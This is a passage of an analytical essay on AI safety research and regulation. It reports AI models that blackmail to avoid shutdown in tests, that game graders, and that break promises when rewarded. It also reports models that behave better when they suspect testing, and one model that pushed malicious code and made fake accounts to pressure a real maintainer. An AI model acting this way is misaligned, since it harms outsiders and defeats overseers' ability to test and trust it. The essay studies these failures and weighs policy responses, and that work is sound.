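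Later events partly support that view. The AI player that circled for points in a boat race and the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass their tests had much the same fault, because both could score highly without doing what the developers wanted. But Amodei and his co-authors left open whether existing fixes would still work as systems became larger and more autonomous. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), compared three of their categories with real cases and argued that such technical descriptions miss important parts of the problem even today.

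Other researchers think that a system that can understand and evade its tests poses a different problem. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers need the system to behave well in those situations but can safely train and test it only in others.

Part of this difficulty is that advanced AI will face unfamiliar situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, compares this to training a program to recognise forks. The program will probably recognise a new fork of a similar design, but it may fail on a wooden one with two tines, seen from below through a glass table. The post likens most tests of AI to the first case, and the step from being a chatbot to "running the world" to the second. Advanced AI poses a further problem because, unlike the fork program,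 it may notice when somebody is testing it.

People who disagree about whether today's fixes will carry over to more powerful systems can agree about how well chatbots behave now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

### How training on human ratings works

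The most successful fix so far is training on human ratings, which turned language models into useful assistants. A language model starts out only predicting the next word in a text. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another. Developers usually begin by training it on sample conversations written by people. They then have it produce two or more answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer.

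From many thousands of such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e<sup>*b* − *a*</sup>).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. In the last step, the language model answers many more requests, and the developers adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also penalise it for moving too far from the starting model, because otherwise training tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

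This works because people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write a rule that defines one. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, came out later that year, and its popularity may have sped up the race to build more powerful systems.

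Training a model on human ratings rewards whatever raters approve of, even when they are mistaken. Suppose a model faces a hard question and can either admit that it is unsure or bluff. Raters prefer the honest answer if they catch the bluff, and the bluff if they miss it. If they catch 60 per cent of bluffs, honesty scores higher. If the questions get harder and they catch only 40 per cent, bluffing scores higher, even though the raters are trying just as hard. Training on ratings therefore becomes less reliable as models take on work that people can't check.

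Developers can replace human raters with an automatic grader, such as one that checks whether a program passes its tests. This is harder to sway with flattery, but a model can still learn to get a high score without doing the task.

### What improved as models became more capable

If greater capability made models safer, developers would need no separate reason to be careful, because customers already pay for capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far this was true of the chatbots of the time. They compared 26 chat models on twelve tests of skills such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single capability score for each model could capture 71 per cent of the variation in their results.

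Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by safety benchmark scores, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score indicated a safer model.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
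|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Avoiding social bias | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −43% to −28% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | −53% to −46% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

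The more capable models knew more about ethics and made fewer factual errors, but they also flattered users more and behaved no better in the games. (The last row is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.) Ren and colleagues concluded that companies could pass off ordinary progress as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. They advised safety researchers to work on problems that would persist as models grew. The high correlations are good news for anyone who hopes commerce will make AI safer, since companies will improve those properties whatever they think about safety.

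A negative correlation in 2024 shows only that greater capability didn't cure a fault, which may still be curable by other means. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten faults, including flattery, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods designed by 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

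This is evidence that fixes for today's AI can carry over to more powerful systems, and it suggests that such fixes could soon be cheap. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure. They contrast these with problems such as supervising work that people can't judge, where a flawed method could appear to work.

### When good behaviour spreads

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, when tested as agents in fictional dilemmas, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of a set of such tests.

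The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. Using a reward model to pick the examples had worked even worse, and the researchers suspect it was a poor judge of how an agent should behave in such a dilemma. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

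Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples quite different from the tests, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These examples brought misbehaviour close to zero, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

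The advice also improved the model's results on a separate audit of many kinds of misconduct, while training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had already seen this in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on test-like cases, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

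The advice result shows that good behaviour can spread far beyond the training examples, but not that it usually will. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

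### Does the model follow its developers or its grader?

A model can behave well because it does what its developers intend, or because it does whatever it expects its grader to reward. The two kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

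Researchers took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early and late in a training run meant to improve its capabilities. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of fictitious documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

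| | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found that trivial preferences about programming style showed the same upward trend on average, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents set users against developers and did not mention the grader, the model's leanings changed comparatively little over the run.

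These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how often the product OpenAI sold would break a promise. But it does show a pressure that safety training has to overcome. Companies keep expanding this kind of reinforcement learning because it produces agents that finish tasks, which is what customers pay for. More of the usual training may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so the training has no error to correct.

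### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

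Anthropic had trained every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 with the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe, so it had presumably trained Mythos 5 with them too.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. That could have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident offline. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every run, even with sixteen additions. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

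The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, and the errors always favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the task.

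Ren and colleagues had found a similar gap two years earlier, when more capable models showed more knowledge of ethics but did not behave better. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark that tested only whether it could say what was right.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
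|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

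GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack seemed impractical, which makes its perfect record less reassuring. OpenAI's two newer and more capable models attacked more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, though, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better in alignment tests, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In other work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell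 its test scenarios from real use when prompted.

### Which faults will commerce fix?

Companies will probably fix faults that go away as systems become more capable, such as misunderstanding requests and repeating common misconceptions. They will also fix many that buyers notice or public benchmarks measure, including much of the flattery and deception that Chen and colleagues reduced. Companies also have good reason to stop attacks on strangers, which bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

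Technical fixes may stop misbehaviour only where somebody is looking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 2 per cent of the time, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 19.6 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test 90 per cent of the time, the overall rate falls to 2 per cent. The company can truthfully report a roughly tenfold improvement, and customers will see a safer product, even though the new model is just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

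Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't say it suspects a test would help, but not enough. Those runs may differ from the rest in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect the activity inside a model directly.

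An experiment like Højmark and colleagues' would be more informative. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe its actions are being tested and another to believe they aren't, and give both the same tasks. If the second copy behaved worse, the company would have hidden at least part of the fault rather than fixed it. Outsiders could add audits the company had never seen or trained on, since such audits exposed the weakness of training on test-like cases. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because neither copy would have a real chance to escape human control for good.

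Developers have commercial reasons to run such experiments but much less reason to publish the results, so outside evaluators or regulators may have to insist that every developer do both.

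## Do laws and campaigns against present harms also reduce existential risk?

Legislators could help reduce existential risk without thinking about extinction, by giving outside evaluators access to AI developers. An inspector who checks whether a model discriminates needs access to the model and to the developer's records and staff. An inspector who checks whether the model would resist a shutdown needs the same access, so a law that allows the first inspection already provides some of what the second requires.

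In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that regulating present harms can also help with future ones, because both call for oversight at every stage, from design and training to changes after release. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can uncover toxic answers as well as show how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to deal with a new threat instead of starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for AI laws from people who don't usually worry about discrimination or privacy.

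In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Casper similarly argues that rules on AI weapons would set precedents for responding to deadly systems, and that rules on biased systems would establish legal definitions of harm. Casper also welcomes the bureaucracy, which could provide "filters and obstacles to the deployment of risky systems". But such obstacles would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which did their damage before deployment.

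Casper also thinks people worried about existential risk have made needless enemies by dismissing work on present harms. A commenter replied that the engineers who build AI often see campaigners against bias as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so it might be wiser to keep a distance from those campaigners. Both could be right, since it takes a broad coalition to pass a law and the engineers' support to change a laboratory's habits.

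### Which measures carry over?

Common measures differ widely in whether they could help prevent loss of control or catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen.

| Measure | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of training | Yes | Yes | Officials can step in before a dangerous model is finished |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Employees often learn of a danger before outsiders do |
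| Incident reporting | Yes, if it covers near misses | Yes | Officials hear about escapes and attempted attacks |
| Outside audits and tests before release | Partly | Yes | Testers can measure dangerous skills, but a model may recognise the test |
| Security against theft of models | Partly | Yes | Thieves could remove a model's safeguards, and some of the barriers that keep thieves out also keep a model in |
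| Bias tests | No | No | A model can treat every group equally and still escape or help to build a weapon |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No | No | A label shows where a picture came from, not what the model can do |
| Copyright rules for training data | No | No | They settle whose work a developer may use, not how the model behaves |

The measures against present harms that also reduce existential risk give outsiders information about, or power over, developers and their most capable models. Bias tests and labels mostly address what a finished product does in one setting. For example, an Amazon hiring algorithm marked women down because the company had mostly hired men in the past. Fixing such a tool helps the women who apply, but it doesn't make other AI systems easier to shut down.

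Even the more useful measures help against existential risk only if legislators write them broadly enough. An audit law could limit auditors to checking for discrimination, and American states' definitions of a reportable incident exclude most cases in which a model escapes without hurting anyone. Auditors would also need different skills, because someone who can compare a lender's decisions across ethnic groups may not know how to test whether a model is hiding what it can do.

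### How Europe's product-safety law came to cover catastrophe

The European Union's AI Act is the best real-world example of institutional spillover, because it began as a law about ordinary harms and now covers catastrophic ones. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. For example, software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, but a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk.

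The Commission adapted its system of checks from product-safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that approach works well for products with a narrow purpose, such as a toaster or a toy. But nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the first draft of the AI Act required a company that supplied such a model only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the businesses that built products on it.

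The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risk, and other groups pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That November, Slovenia, then chairing negotiations among the EU's national governments, proposed an article on general-purpose AI. Uuk sees this as the first sign that governments had noticed the problem. Kutterer reads the article as excluding such systems. Its wording supports that reading, since a general-purpose system would not have come under the law just by being sold. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless called the article the most important of the new amendments for longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. For the first time, an important government was considering rules for general AI.

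France took over the presidency of the EU Council in 2022 and proposed extending some of the AI Act's high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. The member governments agreed on a version of this on 6 December, days after ChatGPT came out, though they had done most of the work before its release. They left the details for later, and a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

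ChatGPT then made the subject urgent. TVBS, a Taiwanese news channel, quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, as saying that without ChatGPT the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed". That may be an overstatement, since governments had already agreed on some duties, but the final chapter is much stronger than that earlier agreement.

### Who asked for the stricter rules?

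Both people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction pressed for the change. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief by a group that included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of talk about existential risk. More than 50 organisations and individuals joined them. They argued that companies developing general-purpose models should answer for their data and design choices and not be able to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. In July the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked legislators to close the same loophole. It also wanted a new EU agency, an AI Office, to oversee the rules.

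Most of the lobbying came from industry. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament reported in 2023 up to mid-October, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that Microsoft wanted rules to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have left most duties with its customers. The Parliament retreated from treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. But in June 2023 it voted for separate duties requiring developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

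People worried about present harms could have written that entire list, but the stricter tier for the most capable models is harder to explain by those worries. By October negotiators were considering independent audits for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". Google wanted them to reject this tier, while Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy then resisted any rules for foundation models, mainly to protect the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). The December 2023 agreement kept the tier and imposed extra requirements on the most capable models because of their "systemic risk".

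Fear of catastrophe had become prominent that year. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Leading members of the European Parliament responded with a statement that also called for a global AI summit, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned in her annual speech that AI might lead to human extinction. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, written by a critic of the Act, reports that Mazzini blames the law's poor quality on "apocalyptic scenarios" and time pressure.

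The systemic-risk tier was therefore at least partly the work of people deliberately aiming at catastrophic risk, not simply a side effect of work on present harms. Uuk, who helped to shape it, is the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy. But these people depended on work that others had done for different reasons. Without the 2021 proposal, they would have had no bill to amend in 2023. Kutterer notes that negotiators borrowed from the Digital Services Act, which already made the largest online platforms assess "systemic risks" such as damage to elections. Without researchers like Gebru, industry could more easily have dismissed duties on developers as the concern of people who feared science-fiction disasters.

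Even if nobody had been trying to prevent a catastrophe, Europe might still have required developers to document their models and respect copyright, but those duties would not have required anyone to test whether a model could escape human control. The more lasting side benefit may be the AI Office, which now employs more than 125 people and has a unit for the systemic risks of the most capable models. Giving that unit another task would be much easier than creating it during an emergency.

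### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

In the spillover discussed so far, a law against one danger happens to help with another. Some researchers think present harms and existential risk are more closely connected, because the harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor may not destroy humanity's prospects itself, but it makes something else more likely to do so or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

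They argue that existing AI can have similar effects. Social media companies use AI to show people whatever holds their attention, which can spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions. In a pandemic deadlier than Covid-19, people who had come to distrust their government might refuse to quarantine or be vaccinated. Divided legislatures might also fail to pass laws against other dangers. A race between states to build better AI could raise the risk of nuclear war and lead developers to neglect safety. AI surveillance could help a dictatorship last indefinitely.

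The argument's strength is that none of these routes requires AI more capable than people. But each route has several uncertain steps. For example, nobody knows how much social media would hinder the response to a future pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their account as a hypothesis. They deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as helping people devise and coordinate responses, so their account can't show whether present AI raises or lowers the total risk.

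Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe would be abrupt, as when a superintelligence with the wrong goal seizes control. An accumulative one would come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and badly secured household devices give hackers a way to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and disinformation hinders attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises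 to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society doesn't recover from the blackout, though a healthier one might have.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Survivors of a collapse would also have books, tools and knowledge that earlier societies lacked, though they might have to rebuild after a nuclear war.

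### What the kind of risk means for spillover

If most existential risk is accumulative, work on near-term harms could prevent much of it directly. Suppose this work halved the accumulative risk but reduced the decisive risk by only 5 per cent. If four fifths of the total were accumulative, the work would remove 41 per cent of all existential risk. If only one fifth were accumulative, the work would remove 14 per cent, and almost nine tenths of the remaining risk would be decisive.

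Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but wants computer simulations to test it further. Until someone can estimate how often a weakened society would collapse permanently, we can't rank the two routes with much confidence.

Which measures count as reducing existential risk would also change. Content labels do nothing to contain a rogue system, but they might help people keep trusting genuine evidence, and privacy laws might make a permanent dictatorship harder to establish. Even so, work on present harms wouldn't automatically prevent a collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Regulators would have to find out which harms weaken society most and how they combine, much as financial regulators watch for a failure that could spread from bank to bank. A privacy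 office and an electricity regulator could each do their jobs well and still miss a danger created by the connection between their fields, so someone would have to look for such dangers deliberately.

If most of the risk is decisive, work on present harms will reduce it mainly through measures that reach the developers of the most powerful systems. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed for decisive risk to those on nuclear weapons. They would include international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. Such controls might be easier to adopt in a less divided society, so other work on present harms would still help, but it couldn't replace them. Kasirzadeh recommends both central oversight of advanced AI and monitoring spread across many sectors.

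### Would curbing ordinary human failings be enough?

Another argument for spillover, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings. Careless engineers build AI badly, reckless or malicious people misuse it, and partisan or short-sighted officials fail to regulate it. Society already has good reasons to correct these faults, whether or not AI could end humanity. According to this argument, correcting them would also reduce the existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

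Swoboda and colleagues accept that better human conduct would prevent many serious harms, but they doubt the conclusion. To know which failings could lead to a takeover, somebody has to study how a takeover might happen. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI had made the ordinary human error of giving its agents impossible tasks. In most software, a faulty test only wastes time. Engineers would see such a mistake as dangerous only if they had thought about what capable agents might do to get a passing score.

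They also question whether every existential risk requires a human failing. Separate teams might each do reasonable work that becomes dangerous when somebody combines it. A defender of the argument could count the failure to foresee this as a human failing too, but if every disaster counts as one by definition, nobody can use the argument to decide what to do.

People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough or soon enough. Leading AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that some must be badly wrong, and humanity may get only one chance to deal with a hostile superintelligence.

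### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that campaigns against existential risk make present harms worse by drawing attention away from them. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Corporate Europe Observatory argued that by discussing distant dangers, companies gained political access and distracted people from the harm they were already doing.

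In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of this Distraction Argument, critics claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. They conclude that such talk therefore distracts from real harms.

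They find little evidence for these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the danger. Politicians kept acting on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. Searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased, and foundations and other donors kept funding AI ethics organisations.

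This evidence counts against a large distraction, but it can't rule out a smaller one, since interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased or toxic material from training data may help with present harms and do nothing about existential ones, and a developer has to decide how much effort to put into it. (Uuk is one of the paper's authors, so this is not a neutral assessment of his employer's critics.)

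Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

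| Effect of reading about existential risk | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

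The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. After Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of effects they had tested, only the two increases in the first row and the increase of 0.18 were clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 points, the only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

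The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They provide much less evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and none about how a minister or a foundation divides a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Do present harms distract from existential risk?

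The opposite effect, in which attention to near-term harms reduces concern about extinction, matters more for spillover. If people feel that a law against deepfakes has dealt with AI, work on near-term harms could reduce support for preventing a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's finding doesn't settle this, because warnings about bias could reduce concern about extinction even if warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about bias. Their study included a group that read only about immediate harms, but they discuss in detail only the effects of the existential headlines.

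There is little political evidence on whether concern about present harms distracts from catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024, he objected that it focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. Concern about other harms gave him a reason to reject the bill in the same year that he signed the bills on fake content. But he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies, and a year later he signed SB 53, another bill on catastrophic risk, so any distraction was temporary.

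The AI Act is a similarly ambiguous case. Legislators spent much of the first two years arguing about which uses should count as high-risk. They might have dealt with general-purpose models sooner if the proposal had not drawn their attention elsewhere, but many of them might not have considered such models at all without a bill to debate.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an example from outside AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some writers warned that governments were neglecting slower or less visible dangers such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. A pandemic takes up far more of a government's time than a law on chatbots would, so the example shows that urgent problems can displace others, but not that present AI harms have done so.

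Competition for staff may be a bigger problem than competition for public concern. The EU's AI Office has to enforce rules on copyright and documentation as well as systemic risk, and time its experts spend on one area is unavailable for the others. Copyright will probably bring in far more complaints than systemic risk. A separate safety unit gives the office some protection against this, as long as managers don't reassign its staff whenever complaints increase elsewhere.

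## Would concern for people now alive be enough to buy adequate protection?

A government can pay for work on catastrophic risk without caring about distant generations, because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this reason is enough. American officials already use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safer road is worth the money. Shulman and Thornley argue that if officials applied the same test to the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, the United States would spend far more on reducing them, even if it counted only the benefits to Americans now living.

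### Putting a price on survival

Officials compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to save an average of one life, so that is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by studying what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and adjusts the figure for prices and incomes.

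Now suppose a programme cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves

0.001 × 340 million = 340,000 lives,

which are worth

340,000 × $14.2 million = $4.8 trillion,

or about a sixth of what the country produces in a year. If the benefit came ten years after the spending, officials would discount it. At 7 per cent a year, a high rate for this purpose, it would still be worth $2.5 trillion.

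| Cut in the chance of disaster | Lives saved on average | Value before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $480 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 340 | $4.8 billion |

Shulman and Thornley think AI safety and governance might cost the government up to $10 billion over a decade. At that price, the work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of disaster by about 2 in a million, or 4 in a million after discounting.

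Most of the disagreement is about the first column. The Transportation Department's high and low values for a life differ by a factor of less than three, whereas reasonable people could differ by a factor of a thousand over how much a safety programme reduces the risk of human extinction. Engineers can count road deaths before and after they install a barrier, but nobody can make that comparison for extinction because it has never happened.

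Shulman and Thornley argue that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years would cut the risk of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent such a disaster in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. They calculate that a 0.1-point cut would be worth at least $646 billion to the United States, including about $517 billion to people alive today. Their calculation uses a low value of life and a high discount rate, and they think the true cut is more like 0.5 points.

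Whether the bar is low depends on the size of the risk. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to derive a 1.85 per cent chance of such a disaster per decade. At that level, the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to cut it by 0.1 percentage points. But someone who puts the chance at 0.05 per cent can't believe the package would achieve that cut, because it is twice the whole risk.

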